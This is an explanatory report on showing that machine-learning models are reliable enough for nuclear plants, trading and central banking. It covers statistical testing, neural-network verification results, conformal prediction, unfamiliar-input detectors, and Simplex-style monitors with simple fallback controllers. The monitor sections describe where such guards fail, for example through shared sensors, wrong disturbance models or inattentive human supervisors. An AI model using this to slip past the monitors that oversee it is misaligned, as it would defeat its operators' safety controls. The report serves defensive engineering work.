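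A developer's record could also provide evidence of reliability. If a method has succeeded on all n previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%. But in this example a success is a model shown to fail less than once in ten thousand demands, so each of the eight would have needed tens of thousands of tests. The new model would also have to be similar to the old ones, and they know of no accepted measure of similarity even for ordinary software.

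### The three settings

Engineers can simulate 46,050 demands on a reactor's protection system in 32 days, at one simulated accident a minute. Waiting for that many real emergencies would take 46,050 years at one a year. The University of Bristol reports that statistical testing its researchers developed has increased confidence in new control software for British nuclear plants.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge this exception to their argument. If each test case runs in a tenth of a second, a system that takes one input a month can be tested in 16 days, while testing a system that takes ten inputs a second to the same target would take over a million years. They call the comparison optimistic because slower systems usually take longer to run and somebody has to check each answer. Testing a learned shutdown function is therefore feasible down to a failure probability of about 0.0001, provided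 that the simulator reproduces real accidents accurately and the engineers know roughly how often each kind occurs. Both conditions are hard to meet because real accidents are rare.

A trading program that makes 10,000 trades a day reaches 46,050 in less than a week, but trades made on the same day share the same market conditions. If a model's errors depend mainly on those conditions, each day is closer to a single test. At about 250 trading days a year, 2,995 tests would then take twelve years, and few traders would expect the market to stay similar for that long. Backtests provide a longer record immediately, but they are not independent tests if the developers chose the strategy because it did well on the same data.

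It is also unclear which value of p a trading firm should use. Bloomfield and Wetherilt (2012), in *Computer trading and systemic risk*, a study for the British government, compared financial markets with the nuclear industry. They found no numerical risk targets for market crashes, and no formal way of stating how reliable the controls that halt trading must be, such as a probability of failure on demand. Firms and exchanges would have to agree on a target before testing could show that a system meets it.

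Central banks have the fewest chances to test a model. Showing with 95% confidence that a model gets less than 1% of its interest-rate decisions wrong takes 299 decisions without an error, or about 37 years at eight a year. Showing that the error rate is below 10% takes only 29, or less than four years, but consecutive decisions respond to much the same economic conditions, so those 29 may amount to only a handful of independent tests. Economists can run a model through thousands of simulated decisions, but the simulated economy is built on one theory of how the real one works. They also disagree about what the right rate would have been, so there is no reliable way to judge whether the model succeeded.

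### What happens when the model changes

Test results apply to the version tested. If a system fails a test, ONR requires its makers to correct the fault and test the revised version. ONR also told the designers of the UK EPR to carry out their confidence-building work, including the statistical tests, on the final software. The reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be than the original. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

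Retraining a neural network is harder to check than correcting ordinary code. A programmer who corrects one line can work out which other parts of the program depend on it. Retraining usually adjusts most of the network's parameters at once, so the output may change for any input, including those the old version handled correctly. Engineers can easily rerun the old tests on a simulator. But if they add the failed cases to the training data, those cases no longer count as independent tests, and the engineers need new ones.

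Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on language models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The applications' owners then can't assume that the version in use is the one they assessed. A central bank that sorts speeches with such a model could avoid this problem by running its own copy.

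Frequent retraining makes reliability particularly hard to show in trading, where firms retrain because the market changes. If a firm retrains its model every week and counts each trading day as one test, each version gets five tests before it is replaced. Five days without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the model fails on fewer than 45% of days. The firm could instead test the retraining procedure. After a year of 52 good versions, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule gives a 98% chance that the next will be good too, if five days without a failure are enough to call a version good and next year's market resembles this year's. Leaving the model unchanged would let evidence accumulate, but the older results would come from market conditions that no longer hold.

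## Can a trained model be proved safe or made to signal its own errors?

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those nobody would think to test, whereas a test checks only one input at a time. When engineers cannot prove a model safe, they can attach a calibrated error margin to each output, or add a detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. All these methods depend on assumptions that hold much better in some parts of a reactor than in a market or an economy.

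### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves or disproves that a system has a property written in mathematics. For a neural network f, the property usually has the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y

where X is a range of inputs and Y a range of acceptable outputs. X might be all coolant pressures between 150 and 160 bar, and Y all valve openings below 80%.

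Suppose a tiny network measures how far two pressure sensors disagree. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and it has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each value from the ranges of the values before it. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where both neurons reach 1 together. That case is impossible, since h₁ is above zero only when x₁ is the larger reading and h₂ only when x₂ is.

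The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and y is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible pair of readings, so the property always holds. If she had asked whether y stays below 0.8, the search would have produced a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y is 1.

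Each extra neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools therefore use tighter bounds to rule out most cases and split only where necessary.

Guy Katz and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, described in *Reluplex* (2017). They applied it to 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes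 for each. The property held in 139 and failed in 47.

### What verifiers can handle now

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. This table gives its results on six kinds of network.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled | Of these, property false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Scores stay within bounds over whole ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 | 47 |
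| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays stable, moves the right way or stays in range as readings change | 62 of 62 | 17 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Line, generator and voltage limits hold within a tolerance | 68 of 69 | 6 |
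| Recognising photographs | 138 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 18 of 18 | 0 |
| Recognising images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 123 of 200 | 0 |

The photograph network is about ten thousand times larger than a collision-avoidance network, but the property proved about it is much weaker. Each proof covers small changes to one picture, from a single pixel to all 150,528 of them, and there were only 18 such problems. A proof shows that these changes don't alter the label, not that the label is right. The proofs that cover every state of a controlled system are for networks with a few thousand parameters and between two and six inputs.

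Stability can also be proved for only some inputs. Ladner and colleagues report on image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs easier. One of them classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly, and a verifier can prove the correct label stable for 66.0% when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its range. In a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy falls to 57.2% and the proven share to 35.5%. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

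Language models are even harder to verify. They are transformers, networks with more complicated internal operations, and the transformers in the competition were deliberately shallow and narrow. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems. But the designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

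The competition's text problems avoid this problem by verifying only the last step. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools check whether the network gives the same correct label to every point in a box drawn around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The two best tools proved this for 418 boxes and disproved it for 662. The 418 proofs do not cover the language model, which could place a new rewording outside the box. A central bank that sorted speeches in this way could therefore prove very little about the system as a whole.

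### What a proof assumes

A valid proof is stronger than any test result because it rules out failure for every input in the range it covers. It shows that a system is safe only if the engineers use the same network that was analysed, the inputs stay within that range, and the proved property is the one that matters for safety. The proof does not establish the last two conditions.

The verifier also has to be correct. In the competition's main track, the organisers counted at least one wrong answer from eight of the thirteen tools, including one from the winner. One tool gave 955 wrong answers, partly because of a single bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. That is impressive, but also a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the program. Ladner and colleagues eventually want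 to require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

Another difficulty is that many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so the network can behave slightly differently from its mathematical description. This matters most when an output is very close to the limit.

Verification could help with retraining. The competition's new specification language can describe properties involving more than one network, so engineers could check whether a retrained model's outputs ever differ from the old model's by more than a set amount. If a verifier proved that they don't, and the old model had enough margin, much of the evidence for the old model would still apply.

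### Calibrated error margins

Conformal prediction gives a range of values instead of a single one, and makes the range wide enough to contain the true value a chosen share of the time. It works with any model. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, sets out the common "split" version. Developers train the model on part of their data and keep n other cases for calibration. For each calibration case they compute a score, such as the size of the model's error, |y − f(x)|. They then sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where

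k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and α is the error rate they are willing to accept. If this score is q, the range for a new input x runs from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Say a model predicts coolant pressure, with α = 0.1 and n = 99, so that k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.4 bar and the model predicts 155.0 bar, the range is 154.6 to 155.4 bar. The guarantee is

P(true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

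Its only assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model has larger errors and so gives wider ranges.

Low error rates require many calibration cases. When n is smaller than 1/α − 1, k exceeds n and the only valid range is infinite. At an α of 0.0001, ONR's limit for a single system, a finite range would require at least 9,999 calibration cases.

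The probability in the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. Fang points out that the error rate with the set they actually have can be well above α. With 99 independent calibration cases and a 90% target, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so coverage of 87% would not be unusual.

### How average coverage hides failure

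Suppose that 9,900 of a plant's 10,000 pressure readings come from steady operation and 100 from startups. The ranges contain the true value for 9,000 of the steady readings and none of the startup readings. Overall coverage is 90%, so the method meets its target even though it fails on every startup reading.

If startups then rise from 1% of readings to 10%, coverage falls to about 82%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem that ranges contain the true answer too rarely when harder cases become more common than they were in the calibration data. Developers can calibrate startups separately, but they need at least nine startup cases for a finite 90% range and 99 for a 99% range. They also need to know in advance which groups matter.

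Other kinds of distribution shift also break the guarantee, because the calibration cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of Covid-19, the scores had shifted a long way in the tasks that failed catastrophically. For those tasks, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, where 1 means no overlap.

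One proposed repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, but somebody has to choose the weights using prior knowledge of the shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead learns the weights from a few new inputs whose true answers are unknown. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses the model's own guesses in place of the missing answers. This method reduces the loss of coverage in image tests but produces larger prediction sets, and its guarantee assumes a limit on how far the inputs have shifted.

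### Error margins for time series

Prices, inflation and reactor readings arrive in sequence, and each depends on earlier ones, so exchangeability usually fails from the start. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, responds by adjusting the error setting after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the setting in use at time t, γ controls the size of the adjustment, and Zₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.005, so it takes nine hits to offset one miss.

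However the data shift, the share of misses over the first T predictions is at most

α + (α + γ) / (γT)

With the same values, this is 0.1 + 3/T. A trading model that makes 1,000 predictions would miss at most 10.3% of the time. A central bank that makes eight forecasts a year could miss up to three in the first year, and up to eleven of its first eighty forecasts.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. A method that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would achieve 90% coverage, but its ranges would carry no useful information. A more realistic method could give ranges that contain the actual outcome on nearly every calm day but miss it throughout a week of crisis, when a trading firm most needs them.

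Fang proves that if the shifts are unrestricted, no method that gives finite ranges can keep the error rate below α at every step. A method has to announce its range before the outcome arrives, and for any finite range, some shift at that moment would put the outcome outside it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Fang's own method instead controls the average probability of a miss, keeping it below α at all times with high confidence. It has to allow for a sudden failure, so it gives an infinite range whenever one more miss could push the average above α. Any method with this guarantee must almost always give infinite ranges before step 1/α. For an error rate of 1% and eight forecasts a year, that means more than twelve years without a usable forecast range. Averaging over only the most recent steps would better reflect current reliability, but Fang finds that the windows must be long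 for the ranges to be informative.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier whose only labels are "normal", "leak" and "pump failure" has to divide its probability among those three, even when a valve has jammed. It will either name the wrong fault or, worse, report that the plant is healthy. A detector for unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch such cases and pass them to a person.

Many detectors measure disagreement among predictions. In a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If two networks assign high probability to a leak and two to a pump failure, the average is split evenly, and the detector raises an alarm because the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Other methods run one network repeatedly, either switching off random parts of it each time (dropout) or drawing its parameters from a probability distribution (a Bayesian neural network).

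The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. If developers set the threshold so that 99% of familiar inputs fall below it, about 1% of similar inputs will raise false alarms. They can't calculate the rate of missed alarms in the same way, because they have no representative sample of faults nobody has seen. The method also depends on the networks disagreeing on unfamiliar inputs, which they may not do if they share training data.

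*Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on vibration data from motor bearings, covering one healthy condition and five kinds of fault. Researchers in this field usually leave some known faults out of training and present them later as new ones. All the methods detected a substantial share of the unseen faults on average, and deep ensembles did best. The study also tested whether the methods could recognise readings distorted by sensor noise. They did worse when the noise was slight, probably because those readings still looked nearly normal.

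The test was probably easier than real use would be. Jalayer and colleagues cut each recording into stretches of 512 readings that began 200 readings apart, so neighbouring stretches shared 312 readings. They then split the stretches randomly between training and testing. Most familiar test cases therefore overlapped with training cases, which would make them resemble the training data more closely than readings from another day or machine would.

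A detector can help considerably and still fall far short of a reactor's requirements. If it misses one new fault in ten, and the classifier mislabels those faults as healthy, the system fails on 10% of new faults, a thousand times ONR's limit. With one reading a minute, a 1% false-alarm rate would also produce about 14 false alarms a day, which operators might begin to ignore.

### Guaranteed safe AI

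In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious programme that applies proof to a system's effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The proof may be absolute, or it may show only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

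*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small-scale example, though without a learned component. A robot measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. It has to visit the points in a fixed order, stay out of forbidden zones and end its mission if the battery runs low. It slows down when the radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for people to retrieve it when the radiation passes a higher one. PRISM, one of the tools used, checks a model that lists the robot's possible states and the probability of moving between them.

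The strength of the result depends on those probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance of the battery running low on each of four legs. The verifier would correctly calculate a 99.6% chance of completing the route. But if the true chance on each leg is 1%, the robot completes the route only 96.1% of the time.

The specification can also be wrong. A verifier can prove that the robot always stops when radiation passes the higher threshold, even if stopping there is unwise because someone may then have to enter a highly radioactive area to fetch it.

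Critics of the programme argue that the world model and the specification are therefore the hard parts, and that better verifiers help little with either. In one set of the competition's problems, for example, the two leading tools settled all 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a drone stable. But the drone was simulated by a small neural network trained to imitate a real drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. Engineers would have to test its accuracy separately.

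Supporters can reply that a narrow system needs only a narrow world model, which can include a margin for what its makers don't know. This argument is convincing when the task is small and the physics is well understood, but much weaker when nobody knows how large the margin should be.

### Where someone can write the specification

Reactor protection and control are the best candidates for proof because engineers already have written limits on pressure, temperature and power, and well-tested equations for how a valve's position affects pressure. They could require, for example, that a learned controller never turns on a heater while pressure is above a set value, or that a higher pressure reading never cancels a shutdown. The power-grid problems in the competition use similar limits, but their designers chose the tolerances partly so that a simple search would not find violations. A plant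 would need tolerances based on what its equipment can withstand.

If engineers can specify a function completely, however, they may not need a learned model, because they can program the rule directly and check it more easily. Learning is most useful for tasks such as recognising a developing fault from hundreds of signals, where no one can write down exactly which readings count as a fault. For these tasks, a proof can still show, for example, that a small sensor error won't change the diagnosis, but it can't show that the diagnosis is correct.

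Trading firms can specify their risk limits, such as a maximum of 10,000 shares held or 50 orders sent a second, more reliably than they can specify what the market will do next, which depends on how other traders respond. A proof that a program stays within its position limit therefore doesn't show that the limit will keep the firm solvent in a crash.

Central banks could also constrain a learned policy rule. Economists commonly hold that the interest rate should rise by more than one percentage point when inflation rises by one, and a verifier could check that a small network does this over a wide range of conditions. But proving that the rule would keep inflation near its target requires a model of the whole economy, so two economists using different models could correctly prove opposite conclusions about the same rule.

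## Can a safe system be built around a model that may fail?

Engineers who can't show that a learned model is reliable enough can sometimes limit the damage it could do. They let the model run the equipment but add a simpler system that takes over before anything dangerous happens. They then mostly need evidence about the simpler system, which they can specify, test and prove in the usual ways.

### The Simplex design

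The computer scientist Lui Sha published the best-known version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis whose committee Sha chaired, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally wanted it to test new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to update controllers while the equipment was running.

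The design has three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally operates the equipment. A safe controller, used as the fallback, performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor continuously selects which of the two controls the equipment.

The monitor's rule depends on a set of states, S, with two properties. Every state in S is within the safe operating limits, and if the fallback takes over in any of them, it can keep the system in S. At each step the monitor takes the current state x and the action u that the learned controller proposes, and allows the action only if

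F(x, u, w) lies in S for every w in W

Here F is a model that predicts the next state, and W is the range of disturbances that engineers expect. If the action fails this check, the fallback acts instead.

Suppose the system starts in S. If the monitor allows the learned controller's action, the next state is in S because the monitor allows only actions that keep it there. If the fallback acts instead, it also keeps the state in S. The same is true at every later step, so the system never leaves S. This holds for any action u, even a random number, so the argument doesn't rely on evidence about the learned controller. It does rely on F and W being right, the sensors reporting x correctly and the switch working.

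For example, a vessel might have a pressure limit of 170 bar and a pressure that can't rise faster than 0.5 bar a second. The monitor checks once a second, switching takes another second, and the fallback needs up to four seconds to stop the rise. The pressure could climb 3 bar in those six seconds, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at 167 bar. If the fallback needed up to 20 seconds, the pressure could climb 11 bar, and the monitor would have to switch at 159 bar.

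A weak fallback therefore restricts what the learned controller can do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to ease this restriction by providing several safe controllers. The system works out which states each one can recover from under current conditions, and switches between the controllers. In tests on path tracking for mobile robots, with a learned controller trained to imitate examples, the system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

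Simplex also makes retraining much easier to handle. The argument above doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so engineers can replace the network without repeating the proof. A worse network would trigger the fallback more often, which may be expensive but should not be dangerous. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design for systems that are too complicated to verify completely. Engineers then use tests to help set the monitor's thresholds and proofs to establish the properties it enforces.

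### How much to trust the model

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, make the general case for this approach in their 2024 report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, updated in 2025. They contrast two perspectives. In the "trustworthy" perspective, the goal is assurance for the learned component itself, through better training, testing and explanation. In the "dependability" perspective, the goal is to minimise the trust anyone has to place in that component. Classical assurance requires an almost complete understanding of how critical components behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for learned components, so they would surround them with simpler guards.

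Nuclear plants already have layers of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a limitation system that sits between the control system and the shutdown system and steps in when the control system is not enough. A learned controller in the first layer would have two conventional layers behind it.

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) restates the position more bluntly. It argues that as systems gain more learned parts, attention tends to move from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which is the opposite of what is required. The argument is convincing for equipment with a few measurable limits, because a guard can check a pressure against a limit of 167 bar without any information about how the learned controller chose its action.

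The case for a guard is less convincing where the guard would need a learned component of its own. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the pedestrians are, and in practice that requires a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both a guard and direct assurance of their learned components. To reduce the trust placed in the guard's perception, they propose measures such as using several different methods and restricting each to narrow conditions.

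*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of the guards where possible. Its example uses machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, which need stronger assurance and might be impossible to verify if they used learning. Some guards can be very simple, such as a photocell that detects when it is too dark for a drone's camera, but measuring other kinds of strain on the learned system is likely to be harder. According to the guidance, guards can also restrict a learned component so much that it becomes less useful.

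Even a simple guard protects a plant only if the people who approve it understand what it relies on. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that safety cases are turning into mere document production, and that AI tools will make this worse by writing fluent arguments that nobody has grasped. Reviewers may believe they understand a system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

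Bloomfield proposes two additions to a safety case. An Understanding Basis would justify why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, and a Personal Understanding Statement would set out what each participant understands, so that others can challenge it. The idea is still work in progress, and it is unclear whether the statements would expose shallow understanding or become more paperwork. But it suggests a practical advantage of Simplex. An assessor can explain in a minute why the switch comes at 167 bar, and can be asked where the figure of 0.5 bar a second came from, whereas nobody can explain a network with a million parameters that way.

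### When protection fails for the same reason

Suppose a learned controller causes one dangerous demand a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are unrelated, the plant will have an accident about once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous demands have a cause that also disables the protection system. For example, both may read the same pressure sensor, which is stuck at a normal value. The controller keeps heating and the protection system sees no reason to act. The accident rate is then

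accidents per year = d × [ β + (1 − β)q ]

where d is the number of dangerous demands a year, β is the share with a common cause, and q is the probability that protection fails on the others. With d = 1, β = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, the rate is 0.0101 a year, or about one accident in 100 years. The plant is a hundred times less safe than the first calculation suggested.

Making the protection system ten times more reliable would lengthen the interval by only about a year. Reducing the shared causes from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen it to about 900 years. To come within a factor of two of the original 10,000 years, engineers would have to reduce β to about 0.0001, the same size as q. Demonstrating that by testing would take tens of thousands of demands.

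Those demands would also have to come from the learned controller. Engineers may have measured q by simulating burst pipes and failed pumps. But a learned controller might endanger the plant in other ways, such as through a combination of valve positions that no operator would choose, and the protection system could be less reliable in those cases.

The experiment with 27 versions of one program also shows how shared failures arise. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write the versions from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on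 a million more test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight programs failed together.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases. A program from California failed on fewer than 0.1% of cases overall, but those included all 323, so it would not have helped as a backup for the Virginia program.

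The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one small problem and may not extend to others. They conclude that using several versions may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method disputed the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misreporting it. The experiment shows that separate development is weak grounds for assuming that β is zero, but it doesn't give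 a value of β for a reactor.

The question has come up again because language models write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification, which used to be too expensive. Versions from a single language model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did, since they all come from the same training data.

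Simplex uses a fallback that does a simpler job by a different method, rather than a second program of similar complexity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) justifies this design on the grounds that copies of a learned component remain vulnerable to the same design faults, while different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer of them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a company that develops such systems, cites nuclear operating experience in which the main common-cause concern was software faults present in every identical copy.

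Two components that use different methods can still fail from the same cause, such as a fault in a cable they share. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case for a Simplex system has to examine, including shared sensors, power supplies, processors, memory and communication links. The safety case must also show that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe afterwards.

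### Reactor protection and market controls

Financial markets also have controls that slow or stop activity when a quantity passes a threshold. In their comparison, Bloomfield and Wetherilt found no numerical targets for market crashes, and they asked what else markets could learn from reactor protection.

Nuclear engineers derive the thresholds from a systematic analysis of what could go wrong and which safeguard responds to each fault. Market controls typically depend on fewer, simpler quantities, such as prices and message volume. Nuclear engineers also specify how often a safeguard may fail to act and how often it may act needlessly, for example once in ten years. Markets could do the same, since a needless halt leaves investors unable to trade.

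How reliable the protection must be depends on how the system it protects is built, and this idea also transfers. Bloomfield and Wetherilt describe two extremes: regulators could restrict trading so tightly that it needed no further protection, or they could leave traders free and rely on fast, powerful and highly trusted safeguards, much as an unstable aircraft relies on continuous computer control. They expect a mixture to be best. For example, a market might be built to tolerate one rogue program, with separate safeguards against many programs moving together and against failures that spread between exchanges.

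The analogy weakens because engineers can observe a reactor much better than anyone can observe a market. A pressure of 167 bar has a known physical meaning, but a 5% fall in share prices may be a sensible response to bad news or the result of programs selling because other programs are selling. A control that monitors only the price can't distinguish the two. Bloomfield and Wetherilt report that experts hold competing theories of past crashes. Some think crashes can't be distinguished in advance from ordinary movements, while others think warning signs exist but nobody has found them yet. If the first group is right, no monitor could switch in time.

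Markets also change much faster than nuclear plants. At a plant, procedures change over months, equipment over years and designs over decades, while the protection system acts within moments. Engineers can therefore treat the plant as fixed when they analyse its protection. Trading firms revise their programs continually, so an analysis of a market safeguard may be out of date before it is finished.

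Some of that change is a response to the safeguards themselves. Suppose a control halves the loss that a trading firm would suffer in a crash. If the firm responds by doubling its position, its expected loss is the same as before. Bloomfield and Wetherilt warn that new protections may also create opportunities for abuse or for moving business to places with weaker rules. Reactor operators can become complacent as well, but the reactor itself can't, so part of the system stays predictable. (Circuit breakers, which halt trading across a market, raise further problems of their own.)

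### People as the fallback

Many proposals for using learned models rely on a person to notice mistakes and step in. In Simplex terms, that person is both the monitor and the fallback, and so has to meet the requirements for both.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them properly. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured a related effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants noticed 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed 82%.

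A steady learned controller may therefore get less careful supervision than an erratic one. People in the experiment did several laboratory tasks at once, so the 33% isn't an estimate for a trained reactor operator. But the task is harder in a control room in one respect, because each crew rarely faces a dangerous demand. If such demands arise once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face one about every five years.

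If a supervisor catches a third of the failures that get past the protection system, an accident rate of one in 10,000 years falls to one in 15,000 years. This improvement is useful but small compared with the effect of shared causes, and it disappears if the supervisor reads the same stuck sensor as the controller.

There may be too little time for a person to intervene. In the pressure example, the monitor, switch and fallback had a total of six seconds. Under ONR's safety principles for nuclear sites, protection should start automatically and not depend on human intervention when a fault develops quickly, typically in less than 30 minutes. If a trading program sends 50 orders a second and a person takes ten seconds to notice a problem and stop it, the program will send 500 more orders in that time.

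People are more useful for slower work. Bloomfield and Wetherilt recommend designs that use people's ability to understand and adapt. An operator can investigate why the fallback took over twice this week, or decide that the assumed disturbances no longer match conditions at the plant. A simple monitor can't do either job, and neither has to be finished in six seconds.

### What the design needs

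Engineers must know the safe limits, and the monitor must be able to detect when the system is approaching them. There must be enough time to switch to the fallback, and the fallback must bring the system to a safe state. All four conditions are necessary, however well any one of them is met.

| Condition | Reactor control | Automated trading | Interest-rate decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Yes, for pressure, temperature and power | Yes for a firm's own positions; disputed for a whole market | No agreed boundary between safe and unsafe policy |
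| Observable state | Mostly, if the sensors work | The firm's own orders, but only part of the market | In part; data arrive late and statisticians revise them |
| Time to act | Often seconds, so switching must be automatic | Fractions of a second for orders | Weeks |
| Safe fallback | Shutdown, provided that cooling continues | Stopping orders, though existing positions can still lose money | None that is clearly safe, since leaving the rate unchanged is also a decision |

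Reactor control satisfies the conditions best, but a nuclear plant also contains tasks that don't. A monitor can check a proposed valve opening against a limit, but to check a diagnosis of "pump failure" it would have to be able to diagnose the fault itself. Engineers can still restrict what the diagnosis can affect, for instance by ensuring that no output of the model can cancel a shutdown.

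## How reliable is machine learning in nuclear plants, and what do regulators accept?

Nuclear operators already use machine learning to sort reports, plan maintenance and forecast some conditions in the reactor core. Its use in accident diagnosis, control and protection is still at the research stage, and researchers test it mostly on simulators. Published accuracies are high, but most come from test data that closely resembles the training data. Regulators have said that no method exists for calculating how often a learned component will fail.

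### What plants use now

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, surveyed the use of AI in nuclear power in September 2025. According to its report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, most proposed uses are still being piloted at power plants.

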